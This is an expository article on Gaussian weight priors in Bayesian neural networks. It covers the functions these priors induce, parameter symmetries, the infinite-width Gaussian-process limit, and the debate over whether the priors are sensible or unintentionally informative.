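# Gaussian weight priors in Bayesian neural networks: the functions they imply and the role of parameter symmetries

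## How a distribution over weights becomes a distribution over functions

A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution, which data then update, instead of a single trained value. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) credits David MacKay and Radford Neal with popularising the idea in the 1990s. One landmark is Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, which Springer published in revised form in 1996. The main attraction of such a network is that it should make less confident predictions far from its training data. Before any data arrive, someone has to choose the starting distribution over the weights, usually a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on zero. Hardly anyone holds a belief about the value of a single weight, so this choice has to be judged by the input-output functions it makes likely or unlikely.

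### The network and the Bayesian calculation

A small network takes one number x, passes it through a hidden layer of M units and returns one number:

f(x; w) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + uⱼx), with j running from 1 to M.

Unit j multiplies the input by an incoming weight uⱼ, adds a bias aⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function h, the activation. The output is a bias b plus the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by its outgoing weight vⱼ. The activations that matter here are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's width M is its number of units, and w is the full list of 3M + 1 weights and biases. A deeper network feeds the results of one hidden layer into another, and its depth is the number of layers. With enough hidden units such a network can approximate any function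 arbitrarily well, as Neal (2004) notes in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, so the formula alone rules out very few functions.

Ordinary training looks for one good value of w. The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over all possible values. It then needs a likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the observed data D if w were the true setting. For regression the standard assumption is that each observed y equals f(x; w) plus normal noise, so the likelihood is high for weights whose curve passes close to the data points. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

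p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

To predict the value y* at a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw.

For neural networks this integral has no closed form. Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms can approximate it by producing a long series of weight settings whose frequencies approach the posterior. Running the network with each setting gives a set of curves, and the prediction is more uncertain where the curves are more spread out. Neal points out that usually no single setting of the weights could reproduce the average of these curves.

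### Why the default is Gaussian

The usual prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance σ². Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, describes this isotropic Gaussian prior, written N(0, σ²I), as the most widely used for these networks. Arbel and colleagues report no theoretical evidence that it beats other distributions, and they attribute its place as the default to its well-studied mathematical properties. It also treats all weights alike and favours neither positive nor negative values, which suits a modeller with no reason to expect otherwise. Many users therefore regard it as a weakly informative prior, meant to rule out absurd values and otherwise leave the conclusion to the data.

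The Gaussian prior also has a close relative in ordinary training. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + (1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ wᵢ² + constant.

The first term on the right is the training loss, which is squared error for regression with normal noise and cross-entropy for classification. The second is the sum of squared weights multiplied by λ = 1/(2σ²), an L2 penalty also called weight decay. Minimising the loss with weight decay therefore finds the most probable w given the data and a Gaussian prior. A standard deviation of σ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and σ = 0.1 to λ = 50.

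The equivalence covers only the peak of the posterior. Arbel and colleagues stress that such a point estimate is not itself Bayesian, because it involves no averaging. In high dimensions, the peak can also be untypical. The density of N(0, σ²I) is highest at w = 0, where the network returns zero for every input, yet random draws almost never land near that point. With a million weights and σ = 1, the length of the weight vector is almost always close to 1,000. Fortuin counts this concentration on a thin spherical shell as a reason to doubt that the prior is uninformative. Whether the concentration does any harm depends on which functions the weights on the shell compute.

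### The induced prior

A neural network whose weights w are drawn from a prior computes a random function f(x; w). The distribution of this function is the induced prior. Neal writes that the distribution of the outputs at any chosen set of inputs is the one that "really matters".

Williams argues in *Computing with Infinite Networks* that a weight prior affects predictions only through the joint distribution it implies over outputs. The likelihood depends on the weights w only through the outputs at the n training inputs, and the prediction depends on w only through the output at the new input. The joint prior distribution of those n + 1 outputs is therefore enough to compute the prediction once the noise model is fixed. Two weight priors, or even two different architectures, give identical predictions whenever they imply the same joint distribution of outputs and share the same noise model.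 Williams treats a distribution over weights as one valid way to specify a prior over function values, and the argument allows others. The argument assumes exact averaging. An algorithm that approximates the posterior works on the weights, so its errors may depend on how the weights encode the function.

Even without a neural network, a prior on parameters that looks reasonable can give surprising functions. In Neal's tutorial, the task is to separate two classes of points in the plane with a straight line, and the informal belief is that the line could lie at any angle and anywhere within distance three of the origin. Neal first picks the line's closest point to the origin uniformly from a disc of radius three. Many lines drawn from this prior leave a sparse region around the origin, because the part of the disc within distance one of the centre is only a ninth of its area, so few lines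 pass that close. Choosing the distance uniformly between zero and three, and the direction separately, fixes this. Neal concludes that modellers can test a prior by comparing its samples with their beliefs. For neural networks, this procedure is called a prior-predictive check, in which modellers draw weights from the prior, compute the network's outputs on real inputs, and judge whether those outputs look plausible.

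Drawing a function from a small network takes only a few steps. Take two tanh units, let σ = 1, and suppose a random number generator returns these seven values:

| | incoming weight u | bias a | outgoing weight v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Unit 2 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

with output bias b = 0.1. The function is then

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8 tanh(1.2x − 0.5) + 1.5 tanh(−0.7x + 0.3).

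The function falls gently, from about 0.49 at x = −1 to 0.17 at x = 0, 0.01 at x = 1 and −0.34 at x = 2. Drawing seven new random numbers gives another curve, and repeating this a few hundred times gives a fair picture of the induced prior.

Neal (2012), in the lecture slides *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, plots such draws for networks with one hidden unit and with 100. Each group of weights has its own standard deviation: 3 for the hidden biases, 7 for the incoming weights, 1 for the output bias, and 4 divided by √M for the outgoing weights. In a wide network, the spread of the incoming weights sets how wiggly the curves are, and the spread of the hidden biases sets the range of inputs over which they wiggle. The outgoing weights determine how far the curves rise and fall, and the output bias shifts them up or down. A strictly isotropic prior controls all four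 properties with a single σ, so a modeller who wants taller curves gets more wiggly ones as well. It also lacks the division by √M, so the variance contributed by the hidden units grows in proportion to the width.

Some features of the induced prior follow from simple algebra. With independent zero-mean weights the average output is zero at every input, and Williams gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′ as

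σ_b² + M σ_v² E[h(a + ux) h(a + ux′)],

where σ_b² and σ_v² are the variances of the output bias and the outgoing weights, and E is the average over a unit's incoming weight and bias. This holds at any width. The mean and covariance do not fix the shape of the distribution, though, except in special cases such as the limit of infinitely many units, where the outputs become jointly normal.

### Many weight settings, one function

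Other weight settings produce the same falling curve as the seven numbers drawn above. The equivalence set of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it. Much of this set comes from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged.

Permutation symmetry arises because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. If we exchange the two rows of the table, unit 1 has the values (−0.7, 0.3, 1.5) and unit 2 has (1.2, −0.5, 0.8). The sum then contains the same two terms in the other order, so this different weight vector gives the same function.

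Sign symmetry exists for odd activations such as tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping every sign in the first row gives (−1.2, 0.5, −0.8). The minus sign inside the tanh cancels the one outside, so the term is still 0.8 tanh(1.2x − 0.5).

Two units can be ordered in two ways, and each order allows four combinations of signs, so eight weight settings give the same function. For M tanh units the number is M!·2^M. Ten units give about 3.7 billion equivalent copies. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) puts the count for 128 units at 1.31·10^254. In networks with several hidden layers, the total is the product of the counts for each layer. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) cites proofs that, under known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function differ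 only by permutations and sign flips.

The isotropic Gaussian prior gives all these copies the same density, which depends only on the sum of squared weights, and neither a swap nor a sign flip changes that sum. The copies also fit the data equally well, so their posterior densities are equal too. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) show this effect in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. They trained 10,000 networks with two hidden units on data that a straight line can separate, then plotted the outgoing weights. The main peak appeared twice, in mirror-image positions.

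ReLU units have a scale symmetry. For any c above 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c leaves the function unchanged. If the units in the example were ReLU units, the first would contribute 0.8·ReLU(1.2x − 0.5), which is the same function as 0.4·ReLU(2.4x − 1.0). The second unit can be rescaled independently, so the equivalent settings would form a two-dimensional surface instead of a finite list.

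Here the Gaussian prior does give the two versions different densities. The sum of squares for the first unit is 2.33 before the rescaling and 6.92 after it, so with σ = 1 the rescaled version has about a tenth of the original density. According to Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, a prior that respected the symmetry would need a density proportional to 1/(w·w′) for each pair of linked weights. That density has infinite total mass, so it is not a probability distribution. Networks with normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, have a simpler scale symmetry. Doubling all the weights that feed such a layer does not change its output, and no other weight needs to shrink to compensate.

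Continuous symmetries create flat directions in weight space, along which the function, or its fit to the data, does not change. Rescaling gives one such direction for each ReLU unit, and spare units give more. Suppose one ReLU unit has incoming and outgoing weights both equal to 1 and no bias, so that it computes ReLU(x), while a second has all its weights at zero. Now give the first unit the weights (√ρ, √ρ) and the second (√(1−ρ), √(1−ρ)), for any ρ between 0 and 1. Together they contribute ρ·ReLU(x) + (1−ρ)·ReLU(x), which equals ReLU(x). The sum of squared weights stays at 2, so the Gaussian density, like the function, is the same for every ρ, and neither the prior nor the data favours one split over another. Kobialka and colleagues analyse splits of this kind in general ReLU networks.

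Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable because different values give the same function, so no amount of data can determine which values are correct. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) considers the limit of unlimited data, where the posterior concentrates on the set of equivalent settings but stays spread out along the splitting directions. Some of that spread is therefore uncertainty about how the network stores a function, not about which function is right.

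ReLU networks can have further redundancies beyond these families. For example, a single unit ReLU(ux + a) returns zero for every input when u and a are both 0, or when u = 0 and a = −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one setting into the other. Zhao and colleagues cite an empirical finding that a ReLU network is less likely to have such hidden symmetries when its layers are wider, and more likely when it is deeper. Therefore, no simple formula like M!·2^M covers the ReLU case.

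### The smallest example

The gap between a prior on weights and a prior on functions appears already in a network with two weights:

f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, with w₁ and w₂ independent draws from N(0, 1).

The network has one hidden unit, no bias and no nonlinearity, so it computes a straight line through the origin with slope w₁w₂. All weight pairs with the same nonzero product give the same function and lie on a hyperbola. Multiplying one weight by a positive constant and dividing the other by it moves the pair along one branch, and flipping both signs moves it to the other.

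Someone choosing a prior for the slope of a line through the origin might well use a standard normal. The network's slope has the same mean, 0, and the same variance, 1, but more of its mass is near zero and in the tails. About 3.6% lies within 0.01 of zero, against 0.8% for the normal, and about 2% lies above 3 or below -3, against 0.27%. Almost flat lines are therefore four to five times as common as under the normal prior, and very steep ones about seven times. Both differences are unintended results of multiplying two Gaussian weights together.

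Weight decay also favours flat lines. Kobialka and colleagues show that, for a given slope, the penalty ½(w₁² + w₂²) is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, where it equals the absolute value of the slope. A standard normal prior placed directly on the slope would give a penalty of half the slope squared. At a slope of 0.1 the penalties are 0.1 and 0.005, so the two-weight network shrinks small slopes towards zero much more strongly than the direct prior does.

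Researchers disagree about how much such side effects matter in networks of realistic size. Some think the Gaussian default is sound because it gives sensible functions, and that modellers should express their assumptions through the architecture. Kobialka and colleagues openly advocate the isotropic Gaussian. Others hold that the default favours some functions over others in ways no modeller chose, and Fortuin calls the reliance on it troubling. A third group would place the prior directly on functions, since people have better intuitions about functions than about weights. The disagreement is partly about mathematics, namely which symmetries alter the distribution over functions and how depth and finite width affect it. The remaining questions are practical. They include whether tuning the weight prior can produce the functions one wants, whether a poor prior leads to poor predictions,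 and how much the prior still matters once training data have arrived.

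## The case that Gaussian weights give sensible functions

In *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1994) concedes that a prior over a network's weights "lacks any direct meaning" and works out how the functions it implies behave as the number of hidden units grows. This technical report became a chapter of *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (Neal, 1996).

Large networks matter most because, as Neal (2022) remarks in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, the function someone wants to learn is seldom a sum of three tanh curves. Practitioners around 1990 often kept networks small to avoid overfitting. Williams objects that it makes little sense for a Bayesian to choose the network's size by the amount of data, since a model should express what one understands about the problem. If the induced prior stays reasonable as the width grows, there is no need to limit the number of units.

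### The limit of infinitely many units

The network with one hidden layer is again f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + uⱼx), with M units and independent zero-mean normal weights. The incoming weights, hidden biases, outgoing weights and output bias have standard deviations σ_u, σ_a, σ_v and σ_b.

At a fixed input x, unit j contributes vⱼh(aⱼ + uⱼx). Each unit's weights are drawn independently from the same distributions, so the M contributions are independent and identically distributed. Each has mean zero, because vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of h(aⱼ + uⱼx). Each has variance σ_v² E[h(a + ux)²], which is finite for a bounded activation such as tanh.

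The variances of independent terms add, so the hidden units together contribute a variance of M σ_v² E[h(a + ux)²]. To keep this total constant as M grows, Neal sets the variance of the outgoing weights to σ_v² = ω²/M, where ω is a constant. The total is then ω² E[h(a + ux)²] at every width.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent terms with finite variance is approximately normal, even if the individual terms are not. The output f(x) is such a sum, so it becomes normal as M grows. The same argument works for several inputs at once. One unit's contributions at x₁, …, x_k depend on one another, but they are independent of the other units' contributions, so the k outputs become jointly normal by the multivariate version of the theorem.

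A distribution over functions with this property at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Its mean function and its kernel, the function that gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, determine it completely. Here the mean is zero and the kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(a + ux) h(a + ux′)].

This is Williams's covariance with ω² in place of M σ_v². In the limit, the covariance also determines the shape of the distribution, so one expectation, as a function of the two numbers x and x′, is enough to describe how the random function behaves.

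Without the scaling, the prior over functions has no limit as the number of hidden units grows. If every weight has standard deviation 1, the average squared value of a tanh unit at x = 0 is about 0.39, so the hidden units' sum has a standard deviation of about 6 with 100 units and 63 with 10,000. With the scaling and ω = 1, it stays at 0.63. If the variance shrinks faster than 1/M, the hidden units' contribution disappears and only the constant b remains. In a network with one hidden layer, a wrong σ_v changes the height of the curves but not the correlations between the hidden units' sums at different inputs. In a deeper tanh network, the oversized sums push most units in the next layer close to −1 or 1, so they behave like switches. Neal's argument therefore supports Gaussian weights whose variance depends on the width, rather than one fixed σ for networks of every size.

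Williams adds that the theorem requires fixed variances. If σ_v is random, all outgoing weights share that random scale, so the units are no longer independent and the theorem does not apply. For finite networks the limit is only an approximation, and Williams expects the error to fall as 1/√M. In experiments with one input and sigmoidal units, finite networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the Gaussian process, though for some draws ten were enough.

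### Smooth functions, rough functions and an exact kernel

The activation decides how rough the limiting functions are. For two nearby inputs, and leaving out constants, Neal gives the correlation between the outputs as

The prior covariance between the function's values at nearby inputs x and x′ behaves, up to constants, like 1 − |x − x′|² for a smooth activation such as tanh and like 1 − |x − x′| for a step function.

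For an output with variance 1, the expected squared change between two inputs is twice the difference between 1 and the correlation of the outputs. With a smooth activation, the typical change is therefore proportional to the distance between the inputs, so moving a hundredth as far changes the output a hundredth as much. With step activations, the typical change is proportional to the square root of the distance, so the same move changes the output a tenth as much. This is because each unit jumps somewhere, and the chance that its jump falls between two inputs is proportional to the distance between them. The resulting functions look jagged at every magnification, like the path of a particle in Brownian motion. Neal's 1994 report also describes priors on the incoming weights that produce fractional Brownian functions, whose roughness can be adjusted.

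A modeller can therefore choose between quite different kinds of function while keeping Gaussian outgoing weights. Users rarely know in advance how wiggly the function should be, so Neal recommends giving σ_u, which controls this, a prior that spans a few orders of magnitude.

Neal's proof shows that a limiting process exists but leaves its kernel as an expectation. Williams solved the integral for units whose activation is the error function, an S-shaped curve very similar to tanh after rescaling. For one input the result is

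E[h(a + ux) h(a + ux′)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2(σ_a² + σ_u²xx′) / √((1 + 2σ_a² + 2σ_u²x²)(1 + 2σ_a² + 2σ_u²x′²)) ).

With σ_a = σ_u = 1 and no output bias, the correlation between f(0) and f(1) is 0.66, while between f(1) and f(2) it is 0.92. The functions vary most near the origin and flatten further out because centring the weights on zero puts most of the units' bends near x = 0. With several inputs, the kernel far from the origin depends only on the angle θ between the two input vectors and approaches 1 − 2θ/π. Function values at points on opposite sides of the origin are then negatively correlated, because most units are near +1 at one point and near −1 at the other.

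Whether this is sensible depends on the problem. It might suit a user who standardises the inputs and expects the function to vary most near their mean. A user who expects the function to behave similarly everywhere would need a different kernel.

With a kernel in hand, the weights drop out of the calculation. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the n training inputs, k* the list of kernel values between a new input x* and the training inputs, y the observed outputs and s² the noise variance. The prediction is normal, with

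mean k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k*.

Suppose the only observation is y = 1 at x = 1, with s² = 0.01 and ω = 1. The predicted mean is 0.58 at x = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.52. At x = 2 the mean is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.36. The kernel value between x = −1 and x = 1 is exactly zero, so the observation has no effect at x = −1, where the prediction keeps the prior's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.77. These calculations don't require sampling weights, which is why Williams calls it somewhat paradoxical that infinite networks can be easier to compute with than finite ones. But computing time grows as n³, where n is the number of observations, so exact calculation becomes slow for large datasets.

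In 2018 two groups, led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews, extended the limit to networks with several hidden layers. As Neal explains, the central limit theorem applies to each layer in turn. When the first layer is very wide, the sums that enter the second layer are independent draws from one Gaussian process, so the second layer also adds up many independent terms. The output is a Gaussian process whose kernel can be computed from the previous layer's kernel. All hidden layers must become wide, with their weight variances shrinking to match. According to *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020), if some layers stay narrow, the limit is instead a chain of Gaussian processes, each taking the previous one's output as its input.

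### What the limit loses

The main weakness of this limit, as Neal also pointed out, is that hidden units are "individually of no importance", because their outgoing weights shrink towards zero as the width grows. With 10,000 units, a typical outgoing weight is a hundredth of ω, and removing one unit barely changes the function. Many people value neural networks because single units, or small groups, can come to represent useful features of the data, such as an edge in an image, but no unit can do this in the Gaussian limit.

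In networks with several outputs, the loss also makes the output units compute independent functions, so data about one quantity cannot improve predictions of another, however closely the two are related.

Neal's remedy is to replace the Gaussian for the outgoing weights with a distribution that occasionally produces very large values, such as a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance, with a scale that shrinks as 1/M. A few units then keep large weights however many hidden units the network has, and they can act as hidden features. Neal's 2022 slides illustrate a prior over functions using a tanh network with two hidden layers, with Gaussian weights in the first two layers and Cauchy weights at the output. Neal thus defends priors on weights more firmly than Gaussian priors in particular. However, nobody has a feasible way to compute predictions directly from the non-Gaussian limit.

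### The argument from architecture

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, share this worry about the infinite limit. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel has a fixed measure of which inputs are similar, whereas training a finite network resembles learning the kernel from data. They defend Gaussian weights based on the structure of the finite networks that people use in practice. Kobialka and colleagues also advocate the isotropic Gaussian, but they argue from the shape of the posterior.

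Wilson and Izmailov distinguish a model's support, the range of datasets to which it gives nonzero probability, from its inductive bias, the way it divides probability among them. A straight-line model with N(0, I) weights has very little support because it cannot represent even a parabola. A very large fully connected network supports almost any dataset, but it may spread its probability too evenly to be much use for images. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, is also very flexible but gives more probability to functions suited to images. All three models can have the same vague prior on their weights, so the differences come from the architecture.

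*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) contrasts a vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network with a vague prior placed directly on function values. The prior on function values amounts to white noise, so the value at one input carries no information about the value at another, and learning from examples is impossible. The prior on weights avoids this problem because the network's architecture makes the outputs at different inputs dependent on each other.

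To test the argument, Wilson and Izmailov drew 100 settings of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, from N(0, σ²I). They ran each network on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, 200 each of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, and recorded one raw output score per image. Across the 100 draws, the scores of two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated on average than those of two different digits, even though the networks were untrained. This held for σ = 0.02, 0.1 and 1, but the correlations fell somewhat as σ rose. Images of the same digit also tend to share more pixels, so part of this pattern would appear under a much simpler model.

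In a second experiment, Wilson and Izmailov took 100 colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and damaged them in 17 ways, such as blurring them or adding noise, each at five strengths. They then measured the correlation between the scores for the original and damaged versions under N(0, I) weights in a 20-layer residual network, a network with extra connections that skip layers. For most kinds of damage, the correlation fell more slowly than in a linear model or in a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the distance between images. The exceptions were snow, fog, and changes in brightness or saturation.

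The average correlation between the scores of different undamaged photographs was about 0.9, so a random function from this prior distinguishes rather weakly between pictures. The comparison with the distance-based kernel is still fair, because Wilson and Izmailov matched that kernel to the same average correlation.

Passing inputs through a network with random weights can also make a trained classifier more accurate. Wilson and Izmailov cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a simple classifier reached 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from raw pixels and 71% when the images first passed through an untrained convolutional network. Adding an L2 penalty, which corresponds to a narrower Gaussian prior, raised accuracy by only another two percentage points.

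Further evidence comes from the marginal likelihood, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, which is the probability that the prior assigns to the training data. Wilson and Izmailov replaced increasing fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. Their residual network could fit the images even when all the labels were random, but its estimated marginal likelihood fell as the share of random labels grew. The prior therefore assigns more probability to real labels than to random ones, but rules out neither. The estimate used a simple Gaussian approximation to the posterior, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

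Wilson and Izmailov admit that the scale σ can be wrong, but they consider this a minor fault that is easy to correct. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c only rescales the output, by a factor of c for each layer of weights. With five layers, doubling σ makes the output 32 times as large. A classifier's softmax function, which turns output scores into probabilities, is sensitive to this scale. Two classes with scores of 1 and 0 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, while scores of 32 and 0 make the first class practically certain. Wilson and Izmailov use this to explain why single functions drawn with σ² = 10 strongly favour one class across the whole of CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the algebra does not cover the normalisation layers and skip connections of the residual network in that experiment. They recommend choosing σ by cross-validation,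 which tests several values on data kept out of training.

They also note that the average prediction over 200 draws is roughly uniform across the classes, even when σ is badly chosen. This is weak support for the prior, because the weights leading to each class's score have the same distribution, so no class is favored on average. The result would be the same for almost any σ and any architecture. Judging whether the functions are plausible requires looking at individual draws.

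### Sampling functions at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tried to measure the probability of whole functions, rather than correlations between the outputs for pairs of images. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, they used a network small enough for this, with seven inputs that were each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output that they also reduced to 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of input values, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4·10³⁸, such functions. The network can express almost all of them.

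Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all functions were equally likely. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸). By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the range from the most to the least common covers 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion is too small to measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

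The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the string of 128 digits. A string of only zeros compresses very well and an irregular one hardly at all. In a sample of 100 million draws, every function with a high probability had low complexity, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. The pattern agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

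P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, and a simple function may still be rare. Nor does the theory prove that a network has any bias. It predicts that, if some functions are far more probable than others, the probable ones will be simple. The evidence that the bias exists comes from the sampling.

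Such a preference matters in practice only if it survives training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, examined this with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped when a network classified them all correctly. They defined each network's function as the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows about 1.3·10³⁰ functions. They repeated the training a million times from random starting weights and compared the results with a million samples from the Bayesian posterior.

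SGD and Bayesian sampling found largely the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. More than half of all possible labellings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, so the posterior must favour accurate functions very strongly to reach such a low error. In a simplified calculation where the likelihood is 1 for functions that fit the training data and 0 for all others, the posterior multiplies the prior probability of every function that fits by the same factor, so this preference can only come from the prior. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's structure, not SGD, is the main reason large networks generalise well.

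The result also supports the argument from architecture. Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network for classifying clothes. The network's test error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the most accurate function they found became more probable both in training and in the Bayesian calculation.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about Gaussian weights in finite networks. Mingard and colleagues used the infinite-width Gaussian process as a stand-in for the Bayesian networks instead of sampling the networks' weights. They also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. The close match between function probabilities may therefore mostly reflect agreement about which images are difficult, which would make the match a less demanding test than it first appears.

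A more basic objection is that simplicity depends on the activation and the scale of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that Gaussian and uniform weights with several variances gave almost the same ranking curve, and Mingard and colleagues describe this robustness as established at least for ReLU networks. It is partly automatic for ReLU networks without biases, because enlarging all the weights by the same factor never changes the sign of the output, and a yes-or-no function depends only on that sign. With biases, the sign can change. In LeNet-5, which has biases, Wilson and Izmailov saw the random functions become more complex as σ increased.

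S-shaped units lack this protection. In Williams's kernel, σ_u appears only in products with the inputs, so multiplying it by ten squeezes the same random functions into a tenth of the space. With σ_a = 1, this lowers the correlation between f(0) and f(0.1) from 0.99 to 0.66. Increasing σ_u further can make the functions arbitrarily wiggly while the weights remain Gaussian. Uniform weights did as well as Gaussian ones in the Boolean experiment, so the preference for simple functions seems to depend little on the Gaussian shape.

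The preference for simple functions is also useful only when the true function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their Boolean network on complex target functions, it generalised poorly. They expect most real problems to have enough structure for the bias to help. Even so, the prior is far from neutral, because it gives about 1% of its probability to one function out of 10³⁸, yet many users choose it because they have no particular function in mind.

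## The case that Gaussian weights are accidentally informative

A strong preference for some functions helps only if those functions suit the task. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that a standard image classifier predicts better with a cold posterior, which gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. They suspected that the prior was one cause, and hypothesized that the usual priors are "unintentionally informative", increasingly so in deeper and larger networks. For this classifier, they concluded that the functions the prior prefers do not suit the task. The debate continues, and Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, still describe the isotropic Gaussian as the standard choice and as "not a neutral modeling assumption".

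### Checking a prior by its draws

The evidence comes from prior-predictive checks, which Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) sum up in *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood* with the question "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?" For a neural network, each draw of the weights gives the outputs of one random function on the real inputs.

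With ten classes and 50,000 images, each draw produces 500,000 probabilities, so the modeller has to choose a few summaries to compare with what would be plausible for the problem. One is the share of the images, or of the total probability, that a single draw gives to each class. Another is the size of the outputs. In regression on data with a standard deviation of 1, outputs in the hundreds would be absurd. A third is the correlation across draws between the outputs for two inputs, which measures how similar the two inputs are under the prior. The modeller can also judge a function's roughness by following it along a path between two inputs, as Wilson and Izmailov did between images of a 0 and a 1.

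Such a comparison can show that a prior that looks merely vague is informative. Gelman and colleagues consider a logistic regression in which the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), come from N(0, σ²), and σ comes from a heavy-tailed distribution over values above 3. This prior is mathematically valid, but the implied probabilities p concentrate near 0 and 1. At σ = 3 about a third of them lie below 5% or above 95%, and at σ = 10 about three quarters do. They therefore deny that this distribution is a real prior for typical logistic-regression data. They also warn against inspecting parameters one at a time, because inferences depend on how the parameters behave together.

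### The ResNet-20 check

Wenzel and colleagues applied the check to ResNet-20, a residual network with 20 layers. They drew all its weights from N(0, I) and used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes such as cats, dogs and ships. For each draw w they averaged the predicted probability of each class c over all n images:

π_c(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ p(c | xᵢ, w).

In typical draws, the network assigned most of the probability to a few classes. A class's average probability across images can be close to 1 only if the network assigns it a high probability for nearly every image, so the network's output is much the same for a ship as for a cat.

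Few people would seriously expect such a function to be correct. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a function that assigns 95% of the images to one class can classify at most 15% correctly, namely the 10% that belong to that class and the 5% it assigns to other classes.

But when Wenzel and colleagues averaged the predictions over 100 draws, the ten classes had nearly equal probabilities. The researchers still judged N(0, I) a poor prior, because the individual functions are the hypotheses to be compared against the data.

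Wenzel and colleagues then tried He scaling, a rule that practitioners use to set starting weights before training. It gives each weight a variance of 2/b, where b is the number of inputs to the unit. For a 3 × 3 filter over 16 channels, b is 144 and the standard deviation is about 0.12 instead of 1. With He-scaled weights and N(0, 1) biases, the draws remained concentrated on a few classes. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the biases were responsible, since each one shifts many values further along the network, so they reduced the biases' standard deviation to one millionth. The draws were still concentrated. Rescaling may have made so little difference partly because ResNet-20 contains normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights that feed them.

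### Why the average hides the problem

Because the prior favours no class, the average prediction is uniform however extreme the individual functions are. For example, each draw from a simplified prior might pick one of ten classes at random and give it a probability of 91% for every image, with 1% for each of the other nine. Averaged over draws, each class has a probability of 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. A prior that labels every image independently at random has the same average, so the average prediction does not distinguish the two priors.

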